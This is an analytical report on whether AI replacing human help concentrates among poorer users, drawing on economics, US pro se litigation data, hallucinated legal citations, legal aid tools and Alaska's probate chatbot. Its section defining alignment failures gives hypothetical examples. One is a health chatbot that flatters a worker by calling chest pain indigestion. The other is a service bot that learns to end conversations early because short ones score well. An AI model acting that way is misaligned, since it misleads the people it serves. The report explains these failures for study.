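# Cheaper AI for people with less bargaining power: evidence from law, health, customer service and education

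## What is being asked and how to test it

Organisations that give people legal, medical, educational or customer help now use AI for part of the work their staff used to do, but they don't use it the same way for everyone. In American health care, some patients pay extra for a doctor who has time for them, which is called concierge medicine. KFF Health News' *The Concierge Catch* says Americans increasingly "pay for the privilege of seeing a doctor". A homeless patient in California may instead meet an outreach worker with no medical training, who asks questions that appear on a tablet. The software, which the company Akido uses in its street medicine, transcribes the conversation and displays new questions as the patient answers, Lookout reported. It then suggests diagnoses, prescriptions and tests. A doctor reviews these, usually the same day, and arranges to see the patient if the case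 is complex. Public insurance for people on low incomes pays the bill, according to LAist's *Can AI help make unhoused Californians healthier*.

Poor people who are given AI may not have lost a human professional. The homeless patient, for example, may have had no doctor before the outreach worker arrived. This complicates the contrast between rich and poor in The Nation's *We All Hate AI*, which says the human touch "has become a luxury good" while AI's most consequential uses fall on the poor.

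Two claims need testing. The first is that AI substitution, meaning AI doing a task for a user that a human would otherwise have done, is concentrated among lower-resourced users. These are people with little money, education, fluency in the service's language, or time to pursue a problem. The second claim is about alignment failures, in which an AI system pursues something other than what it is meant to serve, such as pleasing a user instead of informing them. Someone has to notice these failures before anyone can correct them, so if AI goes first to the people least able to complain, unnoticed failures should also be concentrated among them.

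### Why a seller might offer a worse service on purpose

Economists have an old explanation for why weaker customers get less. In 1849 the French engineer Jules Dupuit considered why some railway companies ran third-class carriages with wooden benches and no roof, when a roof would have cost only a few thousand francs. His answer, which Odlyzko quotes in *The New Economy and old economics*, was that the companies wanted to stop passengers who could pay the second-class fare from travelling third class. Poor travellers suffered, but the purpose was "to frighten the rich". Boyle (2000) opened *Cruel, Mean, or Lavish?*, an essay on the pricing of digital content, with the same passage.

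Mussa and Rosen worked out the mathematics much later, in *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978). In their model, a monopolist knows how tastes vary across the market but not what each buyer's tastes are, so it can only offer everyone the same menu of qualities and prices and let them choose.

In a made-up example of this mechanism, half the buyers value each unit of quality at 4 and half at 6, and a version of quality *q* costs *q*²/2 to make. Under competition, each buyer gets the quality at which one more unit would cost exactly what that buyer would pay for it, so the first group gets quality 4 and the second gets quality 6. If a monopolist instead sells quality 4 at 16, the most the first group will pay, the second group can also buy that version, which they value at 24, and gain 8. They value quality 6 at 36, so the monopolist can charge them at most 28 for it without making them prefer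 quality 4. Its profit is then 8 on each buyer in the first group and 10 on each buyer in the second.

Suppose the seller cuts the basic version to quality 2 and charges 8. Trading down now gains a keen buyer only 4, so the price of the better version can rise to 32. Profit on the basic version drops from 8 to 6, profit on the better one climbs from 10 to 14, and the seller is ahead by 2. With these costs, Mussa and Rosen's condition for the quality of the basic version comes to

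*q*₁ = *θ*₁ − (*n*₂/*n*₁)(*θ*₂ − *θ*₁),

where *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are what the two groups will pay for a unit of quality and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers. When the keen buyers outnumber the others two to one, *q*₁ reaches zero. The seller drops the basic version, and the first group gets nothing at all.

The example gives two reasons for a worse service, and the difference matters in every case that follows. The drop from 6 to 4 saves money, and it would happen under competition too, because the first group would not pay what the extra quality costs. The drop from 4 to 2 is like Dupuit's missing roof, where the provider makes the cheaper service worse so that people who can pay more will not choose it. An hour of a doctor's or a lawyer's time costs money every time someone uses it, so saving money could be the only reason people who pay little get software. Evidence for the second motive would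 have to show a provider withholding something that costs it almost nothing.

Dall'Ara and Sartori (2024), in *Screening in Digital Monopolies*, study goods, such as software, that cost money to develop but nothing to copy or degrade. Because copies are free, it is efficient to give everyone the best version. In their model, a monopolist instead sells degraded versions to some buyers and invests too little in the best one. Competition gets the best version to more people but lowers its quality further. Language models fit these assumptions only roughly, because each answer uses computing that somebody has to pay for.

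A degraded version is not always bad for the person who gets it, because the alternative may be no version at all. In *Damaged Goods*, Deneckere and McAfee (1996) noted that deliberately damaging some goods can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. Advertising can also help people who would otherwise be poorly served. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a platform selling AI to three groups, the lowest of which puts no value on quality. When advertising brings in little, the platform builds usable tiers only for the upper two groups. Once advertising revenue passes a threshold, it pays for a third tier that gives the lowest group a usable service. If revenue rises further, the tiers merge, first into two and then into one.

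This theory has two limits when applied to poor people. Mussa and Rosen's buyers differ in taste, not in wealth, and although a footnote suggests that differences in income would lead to similar conclusions, the model measures only what a person would pay. It therefore doesn't distinguish a tenant facing eviction with no savings from a rich man mildly curious about a parking fine. The theory is also about sellers. A legal aid office or a benefits agency has no premium service to protect, so if it puts callers through to a machine, the likelier reason is its budget. For those organisations, it is more useful to ask what consequences they face when the service is bad.

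### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard answer in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Customers of a declining organisation can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Both put pressure on managers, and a complaint usually also tells them what went wrong. *Models of Man and Models of Policy* points out in discussing Hirschman that a lost customer is an ambiguous signal, because managers may not learn from it why the customer left. Loyalty affects which of the two a person chooses.

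Bargaining power here means a user's ability to get better service by paying, leaving, complaining or suing. Someone who phones a public agency about the only benefit they qualify for cannot leave, but they can complain if they have the time and language skills to do so and know that the answer they got was wrong.

People who have few alternatives to a service can still complain and get a response. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, tested Hirschman's idea on tweets to major US airlines. People tweeted more when flights ran late, and the increase was larger in markets where the airline operated a large share of the flights and passengers had fewer alternatives. The airlines were also more likely to reply in those markets. The paper explains this by treating voice as part of a continuing relationship between firm and customer. The parallel with public services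 is weaker because an airline risks losing future fares, while a benefits office loses no revenue when a claimant gives up and may even save money.

Hirschman also argued that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the company then stops hearing their complaints. When everyone uses the same AI system, a well-connected user who gets a fault fixed helps everyone else who uses it. Once those users pay for a human or a separate, better system, the others lose that benefit.

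### The rival prediction

There is good reason to expect the opposite pattern. New technology tends to reach the well-off first, and this seems true of AI too, at least between countries. Daniel Björkegren writes for the Center for Global Development that poor countries use AI far less than rich ones. The gap seemed to be shrinking for ChatGPT in 2024 and 2025, but it was widening in more recent data from Microsoft. Björkegren also notes that, in the companies' reports, Claude users in countries with low adoption are more likely than users elsewhere to use it for programming. This is probably because early users there are wealthier people who live and work much as people in rich countries do. If so, we can learn very little about the poor from national averages.

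The second half of the rival case is that AI does the most good where people had no help before. Björkegren thinks it may improve the poorest people's access to advice on health, farming, schooling and dealing with officials, and there are some early signs of this. For example, a group of teachers in Sierra Leone used a custom chatbot more often than web search, mostly to look up facts. Using AI to help people who would otherwise have had no help is access expansion, the counterpart of AI substitution.

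However, being able to open a chatbot is only a minimal form of access. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes between whether an AI agent is available to a person and whether that person can use it, given its price, its language and their skills. Two people who both have agents may still differ in how good their agents are and how many they can run.

The two predictions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of contact with AI. Figures showing that richer people use AI more mostly count AI that people chose to use, while the first prediction is about AI that an organisation put between a person and the help they came for. A consultant may use a chatbot all day and still speak to her own doctor when she phones, while a patient on public insurance who has never opened a chatbot may get an automated voice whenever he calls the clinic. A survey of who uses AI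 would count only the consultant.

### Four questions for every case

Each case in the following sections faces the same questions:

1. Who gets the AI? This includes who can opt out of it, and whether price, a rule or circumstance decides.
2. What does it replace: a person, a worse tool, or nothing?
3. How do outcomes compare with what the user would otherwise have had?
4. If it failed, who would notice, and could they get it corrected?

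An invented example shows why the second question matters more than it appears to. In one town, 100 tenants a month need advice about their landlords. The council's advice desk has room for 40 of them, and its advisers get the law right 95 per cent of the time. The other 60 tenants guess, and are right half the time. The council then replaces the desk with a chatbot that serves everyone and is right 80 per cent of the time. The number of tenants acting on correct information rises from 68 a month (38 advised by the desk and 30 who guessed right) to 80.

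On average the town is better off. But among the 40 people who used to see an adviser, the number with correct information falls from 38 to 32, while among the other 60 it rises from 30 to 48. The same chatbot, giving the same answers, is AI substitution for the first group and access expansion for the second. A neighbouring town that never had a desk would see only the gain. The closure is partly to blame for the first group's loss, because they could have avoided any loss if the council had kept the desk open alongside the chatbot.

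Real cases are harder because we can't observe what people would otherwise have had. The council might have closed the desk anyway for lack of money, or the neighbouring town might have opened one if the chatbot had not been available. A randomized trial, which assigns people to groups by chance, can show how the chatbot compares with whatever the other group got, but not whether that is what people would have had without the chatbot.

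### What counts as an alignment failure

Many harms from AI are not alignment failures, and counting every bad outcome would make the second claim too easy to support. An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues something other than the interests or instructions it is meant to serve. Suppose a man tells a health chatbot that his chest feels tight when he climbs stairs, and adds that he hopes it is only indigestion because he cannot miss a shift. The chatbot agrees that it is probably indigestion, but it advises emergency care when given the same symptoms without the stated hope. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, because the chatbot changed its answer to match his hope when the medical facts were the same.

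An ordinary error, by contrast, would occur however he phrased the question. For example, the chatbot might miss a dangerous interaction between two of his medicines because its training data contained little about one of them. This may harm him just as much, but the remedy is to improve the chatbot's knowledge.

Bad design is a third possibility, and often the people running the service are responsible for it. In 2013 Michigan began using an automated system to find fraud in its unemployment insurance. Over two years it produced accusations against more than 60,000 people, and the state demanded repayment without any human review, The Nation recounts. The state's auditor general later found 93 per cent of the allegations wrong. The software made the errors, but officials decided to act on them unchecked. (The system also judged people instead of helping them, so it falls outside AI substitution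 in the sense used here.)

When a company's interests diverge from a customer's, it is harder to distinguish an alignment failure from a chatbot following instructions. If a company instructs its chatbot to steer people away from refunds they are owed, and the chatbot does so, it has followed its instructions and the company has cheated the customer. If the company wanted honest answers but the chatbot learned to end conversations quickly because short ones scored well, that is an alignment failure. Customers would find it nearly impossible to tell the two apart, which is one reason to expect few accurate reports of either.

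An unnoticed failure is one that harms a user but that nobody able to correct the system learns about. The detection rate is the share of failures that such a person does learn about. If people use a system *u* times, a share *f* of those uses fails, and the detection rate is *d*, the number of unnoticed failures is *u* × *f* × (1 − *d*). The same formula works for alignment failures alone.

In an invented example, richer users consult a system 1,000 times and poorer users 400 times, and 2 per cent of uses fail for both groups. Half the failures among richer users are noticed, against a tenth among poorer users. That leaves 10 unnoticed failures among richer users and about 7 among poorer users, but the rates per thousand uses are 10 and 18. Whether unnoticed failures "concentrate" among lower-resourced users can therefore depend on whether one counts total failures or risk per use, and the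 second claim is most plausible as a claim about risk.

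## Lawsuits filed without a lawyer in US federal courts

People have had the right to bring their own civil cases in US federal courts since 1789. Those who do are called self-represented litigants, or "pro se" litigants in American usage. They must show that the court has power to hear the case, set out facts that would support a legal claim, and pay a $405 fee unless the court waives it. Since late 2022, chatbots have been able to draft the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, at almost no cost. These litigants choose to use AI themselves, rather than having an organisation put it between them and a lawyer, so the important question is whether they would otherwise have hired a lawyer or not sued at all.

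### Two flat decades, then a rise

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed from fiscal 2005 onwards. It excludes prisoners' cases, which follow different rules, and mass litigation. For nearly two decades, about 11 per cent of the remaining cases involved a self-represented party. The share was 11.4 per cent in fiscal 2023, which ended that September, then rose to 14.5 per cent in 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025. The number of cases with a self-represented party averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and was 41,490 in 2025.

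The increase came from people who were suing. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while those with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any single year before AI, which makes a local cause unlikely.

Cohen-Sasson, in *The New Pro Se*, found much the same in about 2.8 million filings. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33 per cent of cases before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 16.94 per cent after it. The share's growth rose from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to about three. The share did not clearly jump at the release date, which is consistent with people adopting the tool gradually.

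Both studies found the rise was uneven. Shah and Levy divided 86 types of case into "simple" and "complex" according to how often people had represented themselves before AI. The simple group includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and 63 per cent of its cases are of a type that has a standard complaint form published by the courts. The complex group includes patents and product liability, and 30 per cent of its cases are requests for a judge to review another body's decision, compared with 6 per cent in the simple group. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex group, as we would expect if AI helps mainly with routine drafting.

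This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. If self-representation doubled everywhere, a type of case that started at 30 per cent would gain 30 percentage points and one that started at 3 per cent would gain only 3. Shah and Levy's figures suggest that something like this happened. They give docket entries (items on a court's running list of filings, orders and hearings) both per court and per case, and dividing the first by the second gives the number of cases per court. By that calculation, self-represented cases had risen by about 88 per cent in the simple group and about 80 per cent in the complex group by spring 2025. A burst of immigration suits in Vermont may account for part of the complex increase, but the finding of "no growth in complex cases" holds only for the share of cases that were self-represented, not for their number.

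Docket entries also show how much work these cases create. Shah and Levy matched 46 million entries to cases in the 54 district courts, out of 94, that had full records. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158 per cent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Most of the increase came from the larger number of cases, but entries per case also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3. In cases with lawyers on both sides, entries per case rose from 18.2 to 22.5.

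To check whether AI was writing any of this, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, through a commercial detector called Pangram. It flagged one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023. The flagged share was 1 per cent in 2023, 3.5 per cent in 2024, 10.5 per cent in 2025 and 18 per cent in early 2026. The complaints came from a public archive to which lawyers, journalists and researchers contribute most, so lawyers wrote many of them. The test therefore shows growing AI use in complaints generally, but it is weak evidence of how much self-represented people use AI.

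Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in two large categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. The study scored the complaints on a combination of three features common in AI prose: sentences of similar length, frequent use of certain words, and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints not written on a court form, the share with a high combined score was 13.9 percentage points larger after ChatGPT's release than before.

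Shah and Levy say that they have not identified a causal effect. Everyone gained access to each chatbot at the same time, so no comparable group of people or courts went without. They can only compare the years before and after, and they can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed after 2022. They claim that the pattern is "difficult to rationalize without generative AI playing a role". They are less careful in their conclusion, where they call the increase "technology-driven".

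### How the cases end

Recent lawsuits are hard to compare with older ones because many of the recent ones are unfinished. Shah and Levy illustrate the problem with an imaginary court where half the cases take 6 months and half take 18, so the true average is a year. Anyone who looks only at cases filed in the past year that have already finished will find just the 6-month ones and conclude that the court has become twice as fast.

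Their remedy is to give every case the same amount of time. They choose a window, usually 180 days, and drop any case filed less than 180 days before their records end on 31 December 2025. They then calculate

share resolved = (cases filed at least 180 days before the end and finished within 180 days) ÷ (all cases filed at least 180 days before the end).

In the imaginary court, this correctly gives one half for both old and new cases. But a 180-day window leaves out the outcomes of slower cases, which include many of the claims strong enough to survive an early challenge. A longer window would include more of these cases but exclude the newest filings, where AI use is highest.

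With this correction, self-represented cases finish about as quickly as they did before the pandemic. Among those that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 per cent before AI and 63 per cent after. Settlements rose from roughly 20 to 23 per cent, and clear losses fell from 19 to 13 per cent. Self-represented parties won outright in under 1 per cent of these cases in both periods.

Cohen-Sasson's results are less encouraging. Judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of the complaints with signs of AI and 53.6 per cent of the others, even though the AI-flagged complaints cited more law (a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words, against 4.4). The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (47.8 per cent, against 39.0). Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4 per cent of the flagged ones and 8.4 per cent of the rest, but only 47 flagged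 cases got that far, too few for the difference in win rates to be meaningful.

The gap does not show that AI made the complaints worse, because people with weaker claims may have been more likely to use it. Cohen-Sasson also included only cases that had ended, without giving each the same amount of time. Because the share of AI-flagged complaints rose steadily through 2025, flagged cases are newer on average, and new cases that have already ended are disproportionately quick dismissals. This difference in timing would produce some gap on its own, but nobody has measured how much of the 7.5 points it explains.

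### Was it AI?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* makes several objections to Shah and Levy's paper, including that the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT. Yearly figures from the Federal Judicial Center, which run higher than the ones above, support that timing, with the self-represented share rising from 12.5 per cent in 2021 to 14.1 per cent in 2022. But this increase only returned the share to its 2019 level after a pandemic dip. The share did not pass that level until fiscal 2023, when it reached 14.9 per cent, and it then rose to 17.1 and 19.9 per cent.

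Household debt is the alternative explanation that Georgetown Law argues for most strongly. Americans owed $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind "get sued" and can't afford a lawyer. That would mean more self-represented defendants, but their numbers fell. Hardship could still lead people to sue, for instance over a foreclosure or a credit report, and self-represented filings have risen in a severe recession before. By Georgetown Law's count, they rose 42 per cent between 2008 and 2012, and their share went from 10 to 14 per cent. (Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, who makes a similar case in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, puts the rise at nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013.) Even by the larger estimate, the share rose four percentage points in four years during that recession, while the recent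 rise was more than five points in two years without a severe recession.

Reduced federal enforcement is a better explanation, but only for 2025. After the change of administration that January, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers stopped bringing new cases. People whom those agencies might have helped may have gone to court themselves. This can't explain the increase in fiscal 2024, which ended before the election. It may well explain part of the increase in fiscal 2025, when self-represented cases grew by about 10,000, compared with 4,000 the year before.

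Immigration is another possible cause. Shah and Levy's case types include petitions from immigration detainees asking a court to review their detention. More than half of these petitions had a self-represented party even before AI. The chief magistrate judge in Colorado expects civil filings there to double to 7,000 in 2026 because of both these petitions and AI-assisted suits, according to The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026). Anyone extending the federal figures into 2026 will have to separate the effect of immigration petitions from that of AI.

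Georgetown Law makes a good general point about AI detectors, but its reply wrongly states that all 1,600 complaints came from self-represented people. False alarms don't look like a serious problem in this sample, since Pangram flagged only one complaint from before 2023, although that is less reassuring about people who write English as a second language and file without a lawyer. If the detector misses AI text that someone has reworded, the true share is higher than 18 per cent.

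The growth in AI-assisted drafting is real, but the exact percentages are unreliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a detector that flagged between 10 and 98 per cent of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers then calibrated their detectors on filings in which courts had already found invented cases, so AI had almost certainly written them. With this more cautious method, they still estimated that AI helped draft over a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined in 2026, up from near zero in 2022.

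Georgetown Law also points out that, by Shah and Levy's own figures, self-represented people now lose less often and settle more often. That is accurate, but it leaves out the rise in dismissals. The share of cases that ended in dismissal or loss fell from about 79 to 76 per cent, and the mix of cases had changed, so it is hard to call this an improvement in anyone's chances. The rise in the number of settlements within 180 days, from about 390 a quarter to over 900, is more striking. If most of the additional people who settled would never have sued without AI, several hundred a quarter got something they would otherwise have gone without. Shah and Levy do not report what the settlements were worth.

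On this evidence, AI is the most likely main cause of the rise up to 2024 and one of several causes in 2025. Tashea thinks the important question is whether AI is producing lawsuits that would not otherwise have reached court, and says no one has been able to answer it.

### Who is suing, and what they would have had instead

None of these studies has data on income. The nearest substitute is the fee waiver, which plaintiffs get by swearing that they can't afford the filing fee. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented cases with a waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent after ChatGPT's release, and found no statistically significant evidence that AI-flagged complaints were more likely to have one. So the very poor do not account for most of the surge.

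The share of filings with a waiver fell, but their number appears to have risen because the total grew. Cohen-Sasson's averages are 4,152 self-represented filings a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after, so those percentages imply that filings with a waiver rose from about 1,760 to 2,310, or 31 per cent, while filings without one rose by about 72 per cent. More poor people are suing for themselves, but the number of self-represented people who can pay the $405 filing fee has grown faster. That group must include many who could never pay a lawyer, since the fee is a small fraction of a lawyer's bill.

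Cohen-Sasson also found that 79.4 per cent of AI-flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2 per cent of the others. Habitual litigants who have started using AI therefore do not account for most of the flagged complaints. However, the measure matches names only within two categories of case since fiscal 2018, so a plaintiff counted as new may have sued before over something else.

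It is unknown whether these newcomers gave up a lawyer. Filings by people with lawyers fell by about 3 per cent in Cohen-Sasson's data and held steady or rose slightly in Shah and Levy's. These totals are consistent with more people gaining access to the courts, but they would be the same if 5,000 people a year dropped their lawyers and 5,000 others hired one for the first time.

The people who use AI to sue without a lawyer are a mixed group. Nan Zhong, an engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before using AI to sue four universities that had rejected his son, Law360 Pulse reported. He has since partly defeated an attempt to have one of the suits thrown out. Zhong could not get a lawyer despite having a good job, so AI did not replace one in his case. A woman named Silverberg turned to ChatGPT and Grok because a lawyer cost too much, and a federal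 judge then criticised her for citing cases that did not exist. "I didn't know AI could be wrong at first," she told Reuters, as quoted in DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*.

The Vermont suits are an example of cheaper legal help. People without lawyers used to file about 45 cases of all kinds a year in the federal court there. In fiscal 2024 they filed 1,121, and nearly all of the increase came from immigrants asking the court to order the government to decide their delayed applications. Shah and Levy trace the surge to guides that applicants shared online. One guide's writer had Microsoft's Copilot draft the petition, then paid a freelance lawyer $150 to polish it. Some of these applicants would otherwise have kept waiting, and others might have paid a lawyer to do the whole job.

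James Tyminski, a lawyer who represents defendants, told Law360 Pulse about a case in which he opposed a woman who had no lawyer. She filed five or six very long amended complaints that he thinks AI helped to write. The court struck out most of them and then ended her case. He believes that with a lawyer "she would have recovered something".

Federal courts are also an odd place to look for people with little bargaining power. They hear under a tenth of American cases. According to Stanford University (2026), 20 million civil cases are filed in state courts each year, about 75 per cent of them involve at least one party without a lawyer, and the consequences are starkest in cases such as evictions. Federal courts had only 41,490 self-represented cases in 2025. The federal surge also consists of people who chose to start a case, unlike tenants facing eviction, who are defendants with a deadline.

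### Which mistakes a court will catch

In court, unlike in most settings where people use AI, someone is paid to find fault with the result. The judge has to decide whether the law supports the claim, and the opponent gains by showing that it does not. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, reports that attorneys are finding fabricated citations in a wave of self-represented suits affecting mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments on home loans.

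Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material AI made up, usually citations to cases that do not exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. The problem may have peaked, since Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He largely credits better models for the decline.

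Most of those caught citing invented cases have no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in Charlotin's database on 12 October and found that 885 of 1,492, or 59 per cent, involved self-represented litigants, while 587 involved lawyers. Law360 Canada counted a higher proportion of self-represented litigants in Canada, at 87 of 111 decisions. These figures do not give an error rate for either group, because nobody knows how many filings each group wrote with AI. They also leave out invented cases that nobody noticed, and Charlotin cautions that the database does not track all fake citations.

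Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sorts AI's legal errors by what it takes to catch them. Invented citations are the easiest to catch, because a free search shows that the case does not exist. If the case is real, someone has to read it to see whether it supports the point. Finding out whether a later court overturned it usually requires a paid research service. When AI concedes a point unnecessarily or drops a strong argument, Hicks writes that catching the error takes "a lawyer who knows the client and the case", which a self-represented litigant does not have.

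A company's lawyer who spots a fake citation in a self-represented plaintiff's filing will tell the judge at once, because it damages the plaintiff's case. If the same lawyer notices that the plaintiff has overlooked her best claim, the lawyer has every reason to keep quiet. Judges read self-represented people's filings generously, but they cannot argue the case for them. The court is therefore much more likely to learn of errors that would have helped the litigant than of errors that hurt her.

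Even when a court catches a mistake, the people who can correct the AI may not hear about it. Only 117 of Vaquill's 587 entries involving American lawyers name the AI tool used. Developers have still reduced invented citations, probably because the problem was notorious and easy to test for. A chatbot that regularly overlooks a certain kind of legal claim would not attract that attention.

When an AI cites a made-up case, this is usually a failure of ability. Cohen-Sasson suggests that sycophancy also contributes to these lawsuits, by making a weak claim seem strong to an aggrieved person whom a lawyer might have warned off. If so, this is an alignment failure that ends in an ordinary dismissal, and the judge has no reason to ask whether an AI encouraged the claim. Nobody has tested the idea on these litigants, and Cohen-Sasson says the study cannot separate it from other explanations, such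 as the lower cost of filing.

All the figures above come from people who filed. Suppose a warehouse worker loses her job after complaining about harassment, and a chatbot wrongly tells her that she has missed the deadline to sue. If she believes it and drops the matter, there is no complaint or order for Charlotin to record, and she may never learn that the advice was wrong. Court records also miss good advice that keeps someone from filing a hopeless case and saves them the fee. Finding out which happens more often requires research that starts before anyone files, such as trials of legal self-help and surveys of the public, including one in the UK.

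## Legal aid offices, court chatbots and public use in the UK

AI can reach people who can't afford a lawyer in three main ways. A legal aid lawyer may use it on their case, a court may put a chatbot on its website, or they may use ChatGPT themselves. Mistakes are easiest to catch in the legal aid office, where a lawyer can correct a bad draft before it affects the client. A court can read its chatbot's transcripts afterwards, but someone using ChatGPT alone has to spot errors without help.

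### AI in the hands of legal aid lawyers

Legal aid organisations give free legal help to people on low incomes. In the US, these organisations turn away nearly half of the people who qualify because they don't have the resources to help them. If AI saves legal aid lawyers time, they could spend some of it on people who now get no help.

In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) describe what they believe was the first field study of lawyers using generative AI. They surveyed 202 legal aid professionals and gave 91 people free access to paid AI tools for up to two months. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since the draft paper came out in March 2024 and the tools included GPT-4, as Law360 reported at the time. Participants mostly used the tools for lower-risk tasks, such as summaries, preliminary research, first drafts and translation. One used a document tool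 to turn a power of attorney template into a form that volunteer lawyers could fill in.

By the end, 90 per cent said they were more productive, though only a quarter rated the gain as medium or high. Three quarters planned to keep using the tools.

Chien and Kim also chose some participants at random for "concierge" support, which meant office hours, personal assistance and examples of how colleagues used the tools. In this group 88 per cent reported benefits, against 62 per cent of those who got the tools alone. Because both groups had AI, the 26-point gap measures the value of the support, not of AI itself. The gap also rests on participants' own reports, which may be more favourable after weeks of friendly help. The study did not test whether the offices gave clients better advice or served more people.

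The support may still have mattered a good deal. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a later randomized trial of a chatbot for caseworkers who help people with public benefits. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40 per cent on average, and most in the hardest cases. But in a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, staff tended to use it less over time, and the evaluation concluded that offices had to keep supporting them.

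Glover (2025), in *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools*, says legal aid organisations are adopting AI "at twice the rate of the rest of the profession". This claim comes from a survey that the legal software company Everlaw ran in May 2025 with several partners, including the news site LawSites. LawSites' *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025) compared the survey's figure of 74 per cent for legal aid organisations with a figure of 37 per cent for lawyers in general.

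The 74 per cent covers AI of any kind, while the 37 per cent comes from a different survey and covers only generative AI. An office that used only older translation software could count towards the first figure but not the second. Everlaw's survey had only 112 respondents, of whom 40 per cent used AI at least once a week. It is decent evidence that legal aid offices are not avoiding AI, but it can't support a ratio of two to one.

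Nine in ten of those respondents thought AI could help them serve more clients. The largest group, 46 per cent, expected an increase of up to a quarter, and 17 per cent expected an increase of more than half. An office that turns away half its qualified applicants would still turn away three in eight if its capacity grew by a quarter, and would have to double its capacity to help them all.

Some offices are also using AI to deal with people who ask for help. In 2025, Legal Aid of North Carolina was testing a voice agent that takes callers' details at any hour and in several languages. In Boston, the company Lemma builds similar systems for legal aid groups. According to Glover, Lemma's systems always tell people that they are dealing with AI, and staff make every final decision. But staff may be relying on what the software recorded. If it missed the fact that made a caller eligible, the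 caller would be told only that the office couldn't take the case, which is what many eligible callers are told anyway.

### Alaska's probate chatbot

Court employees in Alaska staff a free telephone helpline on family law. Stacey Marz, who administers the courts, wanted a cheap version of it for probate, the process of passing on a dead person's property, so the courts built a chatbot called the Alaska Virtual Assistant, or AVA. The team planned to build it in three months but took more than fifteen, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026). The courts released it in January 2026.

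AVA uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages, here from the court's own self-help pages, and a language model writes an answer from them. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* says the developers turned common questions from official material into question-and-answer pairs. They compared OpenAI and Anthropic models for accuracy and tone, as Runyon (2025) reports in *Chatbots for justice*, and had AVA cite a source for its answers.

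The models still gave information that was not in the documents. When asked where to find legal help, one version suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. Early versions also offered so many condolences that test users complained, and the team removed the condolences.

To check AVA's accuracy, the team wrote 91 questions, such as which form to use to transfer a dead relative's car. Staff had to grade every answer, which took too long, so they cut the list to 16. *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026) gives the number as 15. The shorter list includes basic questions, complicated ones and some that AVA had got wrong.

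Such a list can show whether an old fault has returned after a change of model, but it is too short to show how often AVA is wrong. A chatbot that gets one question in ten wrong would still have about a 19 per cent chance (0.9¹⁶) of answering all 16 questions correctly if they were drawn at random. With 91 questions, the chance would be less than one in 10,000.

AVA cost more in staff time than in computing. In one set-up, answering 20 questions cost about 11 cents, but Runyon advises courts planning a chatbot to set aside at least 30 per cent of one employee's time for its content and review, and 30 per cent of another's for technical work. A small court may find the staff time harder to afford than the computing.

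Marz eventually gave up on the chatbot matching the human staff because some of its answers were inaccurate or incomplete. "We're not confident that the bots can work in that fashion," she told NBC News. According to the Alaska Court System's official user guide, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the chatbot cannot tell people what to do in their case or look over a form they have filled in. A widow can learn from AVA which form she needs for the car, but not whether she has completed it properly.

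The court sensibly tells users to check each answer against the web pages that AVA links to, but people who struggle to follow those pages have the most reason to use a chatbot. It also keeps a transcript of every conversation, which is a better protection because staff could find a large share of wrong answers, even those that users never suspect. So far the court has said only that it may review the transcripts and may invite an outside audit.

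AVA is a weak example of AI reaching poor people first. Anyone with an internet connection can use it for free, and many people who deal with an estate have money. It also covers a different subject from the family law helpline, so it doesn't take over that helpline's calls.

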